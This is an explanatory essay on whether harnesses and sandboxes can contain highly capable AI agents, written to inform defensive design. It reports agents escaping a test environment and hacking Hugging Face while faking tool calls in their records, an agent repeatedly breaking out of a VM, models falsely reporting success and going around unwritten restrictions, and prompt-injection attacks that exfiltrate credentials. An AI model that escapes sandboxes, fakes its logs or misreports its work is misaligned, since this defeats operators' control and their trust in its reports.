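# Whether sandboxing can contain a superintelligent AI, and why it depends on who controls the harness

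## The parts of an AI agent and what containing it means

Sandboxing is the practice of running a program inside an environment that limits which files, networks and machines it can reach. Engineers have long used it for code they do not trust, and companies that build AI agents now use it for code that an AI writes. An AI agent is a language model connected to an ordinary program that carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as running a command or sending a message. People disagree about whether a sandbox could contain an agent far more capable than the people running it, and much of the disagreement is about which component of the agent does what.

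The model is a trained network that takes in text and other data and produces output. It carries out no actions by itself. Its weights are the numbers that make up the network, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. The harness is the program around the model. Software people use the word loosely, sometimes for a whole product and sometimes for the program that grades a model on a benchmark. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) defines it by four conditions. A harness runs a loop in which the model's output leads to actions and the results come back. It gives the model tools for reading and changing something outside itself, and it manages what goes into the model's input. It also has at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys its instructions, so a request in the input does not count. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai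 and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a practical agent is best understood as a model operating inside a harness, because the model alone does not determine what it can access or how it may act.

### One request through the loop

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent on her laptop to fix a program that fails one of its tests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps that follow in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Similar products work in much the same way.

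The harness starts on the laptop and assembles an input from standing instructions, a list of the available tools with the form each request must take, a note on the working folder and what the sandbox permits, and finally what the developer typed. It sends this input over the network to the inference host, the machine that holds the weights and computes the model's output. The host converts the text into tokens (integers that stand for fragments of text), runs the model to produce new tokens, and converts those back into text.

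The model's reply may be an answer for the developer, but at this stage it more likely contains a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool and supplies its arguments. For example, it might name the shell tool and supply a command that prints the failing test. The call has not yet affected the program. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

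The next step, dispatch, happens back on the laptop, where the harness reads the tool call and carries it out, changes it or refuses it. The operator, the person or organisation that runs the harness, sets the rules for this. If the call goes through, the command runs in the sandbox, and the harness appends both the call and the command's output to the earlier input and sends the longer text to the inference host. The next round might return an edit to a file, and the one after a command to run the tests again. Codex resends the history with each request and replaces it with a shorter version once it grows too long, so the model can work only from what the harness includes in each request.

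The loop stops when the output contains no tool call, only a message such as "the test now passes". A well-designed harness checks the actual result, the changed file on the disk, because models sometimes report a success that did not happen. Macedo treats this failure as a main reason for having a harness. Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, reduces the cycle to ask, act and report, and points out that it can repeat many times with no human supervision. Commercial harnesses therefore tend to cap the number of steps, the cost and the running time, as Zhou and colleagues describe.

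### Where each part runs

On the developer's laptop, the harness and the sandbox share a machine, while the weights are elsewhere. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service in which the company runs the harness as well as the model. Commands in that service run in a separate container, a walled-off environment that the harness starts only when needed.

| Part | Codex CLI | Claude Managed Agents |
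|---|---|---|
| Harness | the user's computer | Anthropic's service, outside the container |
| Sandbox for commands | the user's computer | a separate container |
| Inference host | a server behind an API, normally OpenAI's | Anthropic's service |

Some tools never run on the customer's machine. When a developer turns on web search or code execution in Anthropic's API, Anthropic runs those tools on its own servers, and the model may search several times before the developer's program receives any response. Codex accepts any inference host that offers the same interface as OpenAI's. One company may therefore own the weights while another writes the dispatch rules.

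Where the harness runs affects security. In an early version of its service, Anthropic kept the harness, the session log and the running code in one container. Model-written code therefore ran alongside the access tokens for outside services, and an attacker who smuggled instructions into the model's input needed only to get the model to read its own environment to obtain them. Anthropic then moved the harness out of the container and put the tokens where nothing in the sandbox can reach them.

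A sandbox can also leave some of an agent's tools uncovered. The one in Codex applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and Bolin notes that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), a survey of agent security, says sandboxing is effective only if it mediates all relevant effects, so one unsandboxed helper tool or unfiltered channel leaves the protection incomplete.

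The sandbox does not hold the weights either. This mattered in 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. *On the Loose* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, stresses that the agents reached the open internet while their weights stayed on OpenAI's hardware, so someone could still have cut the power to the machines as a last resort. If the weights had left too, cutting the power would not have been enough, because anyone with a copy could have run the model on other hardware, in a harness with rules of their choosing. Code escaping from a sandbox and weights escaping from an inference host are separate failures, and a defence against one may not prevent the other.

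### Containment and alignment

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) defines containment for a laboratory testing an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly human ability across most tasks. Containment means preventing the AI from tampering with its environment without authorisation and preserving the integrity of what the researchers observe about it. Cutting the network cable removes many of the AI's channels to the outside, but it doesn't stop the AI from altering the test data or leaving something behind on the hardware. The paper's requirements therefore also cover radio interference from the hardware, deleted files that remain readable on a disk, log files the AI must not control, and tripwires (automatic checks that halt the run) that it must not be able to remove or inspect in detail. Haldar raises a related concern about observation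 in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, complaining that the agents in the 2026 incident produced records containing faked tool calls, which puts in doubt any later reconstruction that relies on those records.

For agents in everyday use, containment means keeping an AI from affecting anything outside the limits its operator has set, whatever it tries. Alignment aims for a model that would not pursue harmful ends even if it had the chance, whereas containment is supposed to work whatever the model's ends are. *Option control* describes this distinction in terms of an AI's options and motivations. If an AI has no option with a non-trivial chance of leading to a takeover, its motivations don't matter for that danger, though they still matter for other things, and people still have to get useful work out of it.

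An AI can try to break out of its containment without any hostile purpose. Babcock and colleagues imagine an AGI trained to get the highest possible score in *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have found bugs in such games that let them run arbitrary code. The AI could use a bug like that to set its score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number that fits the game's four-byte score field. But if the surrounding software stores scores in a format that holds larger numbers, the AI could get a higher score by breaking out of the game and into that software. It would then be running code on a server, though its only goal would still be a high score. According to Scientific American, the agent in the Hugging Face incident was likewise pursuing a cybersecurity benchmark.

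*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives a formal guarantee that does not depend on the AI's alignment. It represents the AI as a procedure with no contents, which may return any action that the harness's interface can express, and proves a property of the harness alone. Let *s* be the state of the harness before a step, *a* the action the AI returns, *e* the effect that goes out into the world and *s′* the state afterwards. A policy Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) defines which combinations are permitted. The theorem is that Π holds at every step, for every possible sequence of actions. The proof first establishes this for a simplified specification, then shows that each step of a more detailed model of the harness matches a step of that specification. Because the proof already covers every action the AI could return, a more intelligent AI does not weaken it.

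Moon and Varshney carried this out for PocketFlow, a minimal harness whose interface has four kinds of action. The verified version reads files only inside a configured folder, calls only tools on an allowlist (a list of permitted tools) and stops after a fixed number of steps. The result depends on every effect the agent can have passing through the verified interface, so the theorem doesn't cover flaws in the operating system or the hardware. It also depends on the actions being narrow. If one of them is "run any shell command", the theorem guarantees only what is true of shell commands in general, which is very little. The coding agent on the laptop has this problem because it can hardly fix a program without running code. Moon and Varshney recommend a sandbox underneath the harness for such remaining risks. Their method doesn't cover truthfulness or manipulation, so it can't show, for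 example, that the agent's closing message to the developer is true.

### What superintelligence adds

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including computer security and persuasion. As far as anyone knows, no such system exists.

An AI that surpasses every human expert in computer security may find flaws in a sandbox that its builders missed. One that surpasses every human at persuasion may get what it wants through the people who read its output, without exploiting any software flaw. Babcock and colleagues suggest that past some level of intelligence nobody should hold a two-way conversation with an untrusted AI, and that past a still higher level even its log files need careful handling. Researchers would use the container to find out how capable an AI is, so it has to be strong enough to hold an AI considerably more capable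 than they expect. Even the tests they run to learn whether testing is safe may be unsafe.

Much of the discussion of alignment assumes that limiting a superintelligence's options is unrealistic. According to *Option control*, the strongest version of that view rests on the hypothesis that only another superintelligent agent could stop a superintelligence from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning roughly a position from which it could take over.

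All the practical evidence comes from systems weaker than a superintelligence. If a weaker agent escapes a sandbox, a stronger one could presumably have escaped the same way, but a weaker agent's failure to escape is little evidence that a stronger one would fail too. An escape through a gap that competent administrators would have closed is mostly evidence about that particular installation.

### The two positions

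Both sides of the dispute can accept this description of the loop, including that a model only produces output. They disagree about how much safety follows from that.

One side holds that a capable enough AI will find a way out of any box that leaves it useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that developers could easily isolate an AI completely by burying its computers in a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them. But that AI could not cure diseases or invent anything, and people want a superintelligence for feats that no human can manage. Suppose instead that the AI may talk to only one person, Alice, who builds what it designs. Alice will have to do many things she does not fully understand, so the AI can act in the world through her.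 It would not need to trick or charm her into opening the box, though Yudkowsky and Soares think it likely could. They argue that any channel that can carry a new technology can also carry something harmful that no human checker would recognise. They add that developers are not even trying to keep their systems in a box, and they regard alignment as the option that could work in principle.

The other side argues that a model can do only what its harness carries out, so control should be imposed at the harness and the network around it. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues that computing a model's output does nothing in the world, and that safety should come from a strict, predictable layer outside the agent that fixes which tools it can call and what it can do with them. If that layer enforces a rule that no refund may exceed the purchase price,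 the rule holds whatever text enters the model's input. Haldar calls the model "a brain in a vat" and would examine the harness closely before explaining the 2026 incident in terms of alignment. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, makes a related point in an article that VUB published. She says a language model generates text and cannot act on its own until somebody builds software around it that executes programs. Brooker adds the condition that the permitted tools must themselves be built so that nobody can use them for unexpected ends, and says he is concerned mainly with what agents do and less with what they say. A cap on refunds is easy to write down and enforce, but nobody has an equivalent rule for the designs that Alice receives, which is where Yudkowsky and Soares expect the box to fail.

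## How a harness decides which tool calls to carry out

The argument for controlling an AI at the harness relies on two facts. The harness carries out the actions instead of the model, and it does so predictably. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* that the component that calls the tool is an ordinary deterministic program, so it does the same thing every time it gets the same tool call and the same rules. For example, a cap on refunds stops any refund above the limit by comparing two numbers, so the operator doesn't need to know how capable the model is or what it is trying to achieve. If rules like this could cover everything an agent does, superintelligence would make little difference to containment.

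For a harness to contain an agent, every effect the agent has on the world must pass through the harness's dispatch step, and the operator must be able to say in advance which tool calls are acceptable. The first requirement is a long-standing engineering problem, and the second gets harder to meet as the agent's tools become more general.

### From a tool call to an effect

For example, an online shop uses an agent to handle customer service. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, and the model's output contains a call to the refund tool with an order number and an amount of $45.

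The harness first parses this output by finding the part written in the agreed format and turning it into a tool name and arguments. The parsing software can have flaws. Next, the harness checks that the tool is on the list of tools allowed for this agent and that the arguments have the right form. For instance, the amount must be a positive number. If the call fails either check, the harness usually returns an error message, and the model can try again.

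So far the harness has looked only at the form of the call. The policy deals with its content, and for this the harness needs facts from somewhere other than the model, such as what the customer paid and whether the shop has already refunded the order. The rule is:

execute call *a* in state *s* only if the policy allows (*a*, *s*).

The state *s* is all the information the policy can use at that moment, including who the user is, what the shop's records contain and which calls the agent has already made. A policy that ignores *s* must treat the thousandth refund like the first. The "only if" means that the harness refuses any call that no rule covers. Many systems instead allow every call that isn't on a list of forbidden ones, which works only if somebody thought of every dangerous call.

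If the policy allows the call, the harness executes it by contacting the payment service. It must run the same tool it checked. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* describes agents in which an add-on can substitute a different program for a trusted tool, so the check passes but the substitute runs.

Finally, the harness filters the result before adding it to the model's input. The payment service's reply might include card details the model doesn't need. An email or web page might contain instructions that an attacker planted for the model to follow, which is known as indirect prompt injection. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes proxies that can inspect what a tool returns before the model receives it, and a small, fast model can do the inspection. The inspection has to happen at this stage because, once planted text has steered an agent into sending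 data out, the log records only a successful, authorised request.

### The reference monitor

Operating system designers faced the same problem long before language models existed. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a reference monitor, a component that stands between programs and the data they request and allows or denies each access. He set three conditions for it. Every access must go through the monitor, the programs it governs must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

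*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* applies this thinking to agents. It compares the harness to the kernel, the core of an operating system, and tool calls to system calls, which ordinary programs use to ask the kernel to open a file or send data. The model is like an untrusted user. A kernel is supposed to protect the machine whatever its users do, so a harness should enforce its policy even when an attacker fully controls the model's output.

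Many harnesses fall short of Anderson's conditions. The same survey tested four open-source agents and found that all four enforced file permissions at the same privilege level at which they processed input, so the code that guards the files has no special protection from a fault in the code that handles untrusted text. Some of the agents' security rules were only sentences in the model's instructions, which later text can override. OpenClaw, the best known of the four, had more than 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in roughly its first half year, five of them critical.

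A sound check also can't stop anything that happens before it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three such flaws in Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code processed material from a project folder before the user had said whether to trust that folder, so an attacker's code could run without the user's consent. Anthropic fixed the flaws by delaying that processing until the user had answered. Codex's sandbox leaves a different gap because it covers only Codex's own shell tool.

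A simple harness has an advantage on the third condition. PocketFlow is so small that Moon and Varshney could prove their theorem about it. A harness with a shell, plug-ins and tools from several suppliers is far harder to analyse.

### Brooker's refund agent

Marc Brooker's "box" is meant to satisfy the first two conditions by sitting outside the agent. In Brooker's cloud version, the agent runs in an isolated environment whose only opening is a gateway. Network controls stop the agent from sending anything by another route. The operator decides at the gateway which tools the agent has and what it may do with each.

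The shop's refund policy caps each refund at the purchase price and allows only one refund per order. If *p*ᵢ is the price of order *i* and *R* is the set of orders already refunded, the policy allows a refund of *x* dollars on order *i* only if *x* ≤ *p*ᵢ and *i* is not in *R*. After each refund, the harness adds the order to *R*. However many calls the agent makes, total refunds can't exceed the sum of all the prices. For a shop with 200 orders averaging $60, that limit is 200 × $60 = $12,000.

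This limit holds even if an attacker controls every word the model reads. The policy would still allow the agent to refund all 200 orders to customers who were happy with their purchases. The operator has capped the blast radius, the most damage the agent could do with its access, without being able to tell a good refund from a bad one.

Brooker also prints a sample policy to show the notation that the gateway uses. It permits a particular agent to call the refund tool when the amount is below $500. The sample has no clause about orders or earlier refunds, so on its own it would not limit the total. The agent could make 1,000 calls for $499 each and pay out $499,000.

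An operator can cap daily refunds by keeping the budget and a running total in the state. Let *T* be the amount refunded so far today and *B* the daily budget. The policy then allows a refund of *x* only if *T* + *x* ≤ *B*, and the harness updates *T* after each payment. If the harness handles several calls at once, it has to check and update *T* in a single step. Otherwise, two calls could both be checked against the old total and together exceed the budget.

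Even the $12,000 figure depends on the agent's other tools. If one of them can create orders or edit prices, the sum of the prices is no longer fixed, and the refund rule limits much less than it seems to. An operator therefore has to check all the tools together before relying on a rule about any one of them.

### Rules that depend on the task

The refund agent has one job, so its policy can stay the same for months. A general assistant is harder to write rules for because the right rule depends on the task. If the user asks it to update a colleague, it should be able to send an email, but if the user asks it to summarise the inbox, an outgoing email may mean that the assistant is following a planted instruction. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by having a language model write a policy for each task, which ordinary software then enforces.

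A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to a named tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. For every tool call, the software checks the forbidding rules before the allowing ones, and it blocks the call if no rule applies. In Shi and colleagues' running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email from Alice. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs more tools and the policy has to change. But the email's text comes from outside, and an attacker could have written it.

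Progent decides whether a policy update needs approval by comparing the new policy with the old one. If the new policy allows only tool calls that the old one already allowed, it takes effect automatically. If it allows even one additional call, it needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, makes the comparison, so the result doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can shrink but not grow. In the example, one of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox, but no rule allows sending email, and an update to allow it would need approval.

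Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material that the agent reads. With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without a defence. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these runs, the researchers approved every policy expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies instead, no AgentDojo attacks succeeded, though the experiment assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness. Only 6% of the policy updates needed approval.

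CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, protects the plan from outside material. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that it divides the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request but no outside material, and writes a short program setting out the steps. A quarantined model reads the emails and web pages but has no tools, and can only return values for the program to use. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

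Suppose the task is to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him a message about a meeting. A planted instruction in the channel might make the quarantined model return the wrong address, but it can't add a step to a program that already exists. As a second defence, against the wrong address, the interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it, and checks these labels against a policy before each tool call. The policy can, for example, block a call that would send a private document to an address taken from untrusted text.

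Blocking attacks in this way can make an agent complete fewer tasks and use more tokens. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reran adapted versions of CaMeL and Progent on the same AgentDojo tasks. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks that had no attack in them. Progent completed 59 of the 97 and let at least 20 of the attacks through. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that output rose from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000 on 17 tasks, while input rose by about two thirds.

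CaMeL's guarantee also covers only a single agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which one agent hands work to others and CaMeL protects each agent. The second agent treats whatever the first one sends as its user's request. If the first includes text from a database in that message, the second agent's privileged model treats it as an instruction, so an attacker who wrote the text can change the plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by sending instructions and data through separate channels. On their benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with separate channels. The gap was small in practice, but an operator who assumed the guarantee held between agents would have been wrong. The extra protection reduced the number of tasks the agents completed, though only modestly for the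 strongest models.

Some rules also can't be expressed well as a check on each call. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a security team wants its agent to resolve every incident ticket, or pass it on to the incident response team, before finishing. Refusing calls can't make the agent do this. Their system, CaMeLoT, examines the whole plan before anything runs. It maps every path the plan's execution could take, then uses a model checker, software that searches such maps exhaustively, to look for a path that breaks the rule. If it finds one, the privileged model gets a description of the failure and writes a new plan. The method simplifies loops to keep the map finite, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

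How much of this applies to a superintelligence depends on who the adversary is. Progent and CaMeL both assume an honest user and an attacker who can only plant text in what the agent reads. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists three gaps in CaMeL's security: trust in the first prompt, manipulation of the output, and side channels, which leak information through by-products such as timing. An AI with its own aims would be a different kind of adversary because it would write the plan in CaMeL. In Progent's automatic settings, it would write the first policy, which the harness accepts without review.

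Only the rules that people wrote beforehand would still hold. In Progent, these are generic policies, and a policy written for a task can't permit what a generic one forbids. CaMeL's checks on individual calls can also stop some harmful actions when the plan itself is bad. But as with Brooker's method, the operator then has to know in advance what to forbid.

### When one permitted call can do almost anything

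A refund call has one effect, and its arguments set the size of that effect. A shell tool takes a command as its argument, and the command can be a program of any length. A policy that permits the shell therefore permits many different effects, and the harness can't tell from the tool's name which one a call will have. Reading the command helps only a little, because the command can run a script whose contents it doesn't show.

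*Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) examined whether removing an agent's tools also removes the effects those tools produce, using one session of a commercial coding agent. The agent listed its 143 tools and sorted what they could do into ten classes of effect, such as writing a file or contacting a person. For each class, the paper considered what would happen if the operator removed every tool that produced that effect except the shell. In five classes the effect would remain available, so the agent could still write files, start processes, reach the network, change the code repository and read secrets stored in its environment. The other five classes, which included publishing something and starting another agent, required credentials that the shell didn't have. The missing credentials contained those effects, and removing the tools contributed nothing.

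The inventory covers a single session, and the agent sorted the tools based on their own descriptions. It also leaves out the permission system, which may stop individual calls. But the basic point hardly depends on the exact count, because a command line offers many ways to write a file.

A related test by Takashita shows how lists of forbidden names go out of date. A trading application had a check that searched its AI module for a list of dangerous function names. One listed name appeared nowhere in the code, while the functions that placed orders weren't listed. Takashita planted eight violations, and the name search caught two. A program that traced which functions the AI module could reach, directly or through other functions, caught all eight. On a second application, though, the tracing program at first reported three dangerous routes when there were eleven, because it didn't recognise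 two features of that code.

Even a narrow tool may do more than described. Adam and colleagues give the example of a tool described only as writing text to a file. Its code also sends the length of the text to a metrics service, which could be a leak for a company working on private code. The harness approved a file write and has no way to detect the rest, especially if the tool runs on another company's server. Brooker's condition that nobody can use the permitted tools for unexpected purposes is meant to address this problem. He thinks much of the work is already done, because cloud services generally assume that their clients may be hostile.

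Two calls can also cause harm together when each is acceptable on its own. Adam and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and later asks it to publish the project. The file contains a private key, so publishing the project publishes the key. They observed this with Claude 4.5 Haiku, and no attacker was involved. A policy could prevent this if the state *s* recorded that the project now contained a secret. CaMeL's labels are meant for that kind of record, but they only describe values that pass through its interpreter. If a shell command copies the file, something else has to track what the copy contains.

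For tools with hidden effects, Adam and colleagues propose analysing the tool's code in advance to produce a summary of everything it might do, such as writing files or contacting the network. The harness would consult the summary before each call. Code analysis can't determine which file a tool will write to on a given occasion, so the tool's developer would also put a small sandbox around each effect, and the harness would send limits on those effects with the call. A preliminary test on one real tool server found effects that no sandbox covered. The approach requires the developer's cooperation and proof that the server is running the analysed code.

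These problems can occur with any model, but intelligence makes them worse. Anthropic reports that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by going around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. A superintelligence couldn't make $600 satisfy a $500 limit. But with a shell and a difficult goal, it could choose from an enormous number of permitted actions, and the operator would have considered very few of them. Progent has the same limitation on a smaller scale. It can't stop an attacker from influencing which of several legitimate products an agent buys, because the rules allow all of those purchases.

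### A rule, a classifier or a person

When nobody can write a rule in advance, a person or a classifier usually has to judge the individual tool call. A classifier is a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Anthropic has published figures for both methods.

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked the user's permission before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. In Anthropic's usage data, users approved roughly 93% of these requests. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so a careful user would also approve most requests, and the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also found that the more requests users saw, the less attention they gave each one. Anthropic noticed this approval fatigue within weeks of the launch. Another difficulty, raised by Adam and colleagues, is that permission prompts depend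 on the user understanding what a command will do.

As a first remedy, Anthropic put the agent in a sandbox that allowed writing only inside the project folder and blocked the network by default. The agent could then work mostly without asking within those limits, and the number of permission prompts fell by 84%. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it was working. To interrupt, a user has to be watching and able to tell when the work has gone wrong. Anthropic expects this to get harder as agents write more ambitious commands and users run several agents at once.

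The second remedy was auto mode, which uses a classifier to make many of these decisions without the user. It stops roughly 83% of overeager actions, those that go beyond what the user wanted, so about one in six gets through. If an agent attempted ten such actions and each had an independent 83% chance of being caught, all ten would be stopped only about 16% of the time (0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.16). In practice the chances won't be independent, because a classifier that misses one kind of action will probably miss it again. A classifier is therefore useful against occasional mistakes but much weaker against an agent that keeps trying or learns what it misses.

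A classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes also has little evidence of a problem when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt that read like routine work. Claude sent out the employee's credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have worked, which here meant keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach and blocking the outgoing traffic.

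A fixed rule gives the same result on the ten-thousandth call as on the first, but it can't be relied on in cases its author didn't foresee. A person may notice that a permitted action makes no sense for the task, but only while paying attention. Progent is one way to combine the two. The solver settles the 94% of policy updates that grant nothing new, and the reviewer sees only the rest. A person or a classifier responds to how a request looks, so a superintelligence far better than humans at persuasion could make its requests look acceptable, whereas persuasion has no effect on a numerical limit.

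### Approval when agents can start other agents

The second refund policy cost the shop $499,000 because it limited each call but not the total. The same problem arises when one of the agent's tools can start another agent. The new agent may have the same tool, so each approval can lead to further requests.

Takashita models this as a branching process, which Watson and Galton described in an 1875 paper on the extinction of families. Suppose that each agent makes *b* requests to start another agent, and that the harness approves each request independently with probability *p*. Each agent then starts an average of *m* = *bp* new ones. If *m* is at most 1, which means that *p* is at most 1/*b*, the population is certain to die out eventually. If *m* is greater than 1, there is some chance that it will keep growing forever.

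With three requests per agent, that threshold is an approval rate of one third. If the harness approves 30% of requests, *m* is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 and the process dies out, after an average of ten agents including the first. If it approves 40%, *m* is 1.2 and the population can grow, with about a 44% chance of never dying out. Someone reading the log would see that the harness refused 60% of requests and might well think the control was working.

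Takashita's simulations agreed with the theory. They counted a population as escaped once it reached 100,000 agents. With eight requests per agent, no populations escaped at *m* = 0.9 and 21% did at *m* = 1.1. Takashita concludes that refusing requests is insufficient above the threshold, and that it isn't needed below. The second claim is misleading because refusals keep the rate below the threshold. If no requests were refused, three per agent would mean *m* = 3.

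Anthropic's 93% approval rate covers permission requests of every kind, so it doesn't directly measure how often people approve requests to start agents. If they approved those at a similar rate, and each agent made two such requests, *m* would be about 1.86. A reviewer would have to refuse more than half of the requests to keep *m* below the threshold.

The model's weakest assumption is that approvals are independent. A harness that took its past refusals into account would violate it, as Takashita notes, and so would a person who became suspicious after the tenth request. An agent could also learn which requests succeed and make more of those, which would raise *p* over time. The agent would then have some control over the approval rate, and a more persuasive agent would have more.

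A limit on the total number of agents avoids this difficulty. In Takashita's simulations with *m* = 2, about 90% of populations escaped without a limit, and none escaped under a cap of 4,096 activations. This result follows from arithmetic, since 4,096 is less than 100,000, and it holds however the agents word their requests. As with the shop's daily budget, the harness needs a running count that the agents can't change. The cap doesn't restrict what each agent can do with its own tools.

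## What a sandbox blocks and what it has to let through

A harness often can't determine in advance what a shell command will do, so operators run such commands in a sandbox, where the same limits apply whatever code runs. Operators then depend on the software that enforces those limits. They also have to leave some channels open for input and output, because an agent that receives nothing and returns nothing is useless.

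### Five kinds of boundary

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much software the confined code shares with the rest of the machine. Any flaw in that shared software is a possible way out.

In the lightest kind, a process sandbox, the operating system's kernel lets a command write only to certain folders and open only certain network connections. Claude Code does this with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The command still sends its requests to the same kernel as everything else on the laptop, so the sandbox is secure only if no permitted request can trigger a flaw in that kernel. gVisor's developers, who offer an open-source alternative, describe a program confined this way as one system call away from compromising the host. They add that the restrictions must fit the program. A configuration loose enough for most programs leaves most of the kernel exposed, and a coding agent may run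 almost any program.

A container gives a program its own view of the files, the running processes and the network. The host's kernel maintains these separate views, so, as with a process sandbox, the program needs only a flaw in that kernel to escape. The usual view that containers are stronger than process sandboxes is only a rough rule. Anthropic rates its own process sandbox as "Good" and says a container's strength depends on how the operator sets it up.

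gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. Its main component, the Sentry, is an independent reimplementation of Linux's system calls that runs on the host as an ordinary program. If the confined code asks for its process number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in its own table and the host's kernel never receives the request. Other requests require the Sentry to make system calls of its own, from a restricted set, but it never passes the program's calls straight through. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code. The software that starts the container must also be sound, and gVisor leaves attacks on the processor hardware to the host's defences. If the code uses a graphics chip, the chip's driver matters too. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* warns that gVisor doesn't protect against every flaw in Nvidia's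 driver.

A virtual machine (VM) runs a complete operating system with its own kernel. The processor keeps the VM separate from the host and passes control to a program called the hypervisor only at certain events. A flaw in the VM's kernel therefore doesn't directly expose the host. But the hypervisor and the code that imitates disks, network cards and other devices must still be free of flaws. gVisor's *Security Model* points out that this device code can be more complex than a simple system call, and that exploiting it is just as dangerous. Anthropic's guide to secure deployment also says that VMs aren't automatically more secure than gVisor.

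In 2026, Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits gave a preview version of GPT-5.6-Cyber the task of breaking out of an ordinary VM. SC Media's *AI agent repeatedly escapes virtual machine in security test* reports that the agent succeeded, and that it found another way out after each update to the host's software. By the end it was using previously unreported flaws. Bruce Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) relays the conclusion that an off-the-shelf VM exposes too much software to hold an agent with such skills. Even display support gives the agent more to attack.

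Schneier says of using a VM for this purpose, "It won't work", which is a stronger conclusion than the test supports. A reader's comment under his post quotes the tester on a second target, Firecracker, a VM system designed for security that imitates very few devices. The agent froze the machine but didn't escape, although the tester thought it might have with more time. The minimal design was clearly harder to break, and it needn't be slow, since Firecracker can start a VM in under 125 milliseconds.

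The strongest boundary is a separate computer with no network connection. The confined code shares no kernel, hypervisor or processor with anything outside, so flaws in those components don't give it a way out as they could in the other designs. The boundary depends on the missing connection and on the people who control access to the room. The software that opens the results on another machine must still be sound, and Babcock and colleagues' concern about radio signals from the hardware also applies here. An isolated agent also needs its model, so the inference host has to be isolated with it. A company that rents a model over the internet can't arrange that, because it doesn't have the weights.

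### The harness inside or outside

Anthropic uses three of these boundaries in its own products and explains the choice partly by who the users are. Developers can usually read a shell command and judge whether to allow it, but office workers usually can't, so they need a boundary that doesn't depend on approving exceptions.

| Product | Where model-written code runs | What the code can reach | What the user must judge |
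|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | temporary files, deleted after the session | no commands |
| Claude Code | a process sandbox on the user's computer | files it may read, and a project folder it may change | commands that need an exception |
| Claude Cowork | a VM on the user's computer | folders the user attaches, and approved network destinations | which folders to attach |

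The claude.ai design risks the least damage but also allows the least useful work, because the agent can't touch the user's files or keep a workspace. Its sandbox mainly protects Anthropic's servers and keeps customers' sessions apart. Cowork has to work on real files, so its designers limited the possible damage by keeping passwords and keys outside the VM. They also let users attach a folder as read-only, or with permission to write but not delete.

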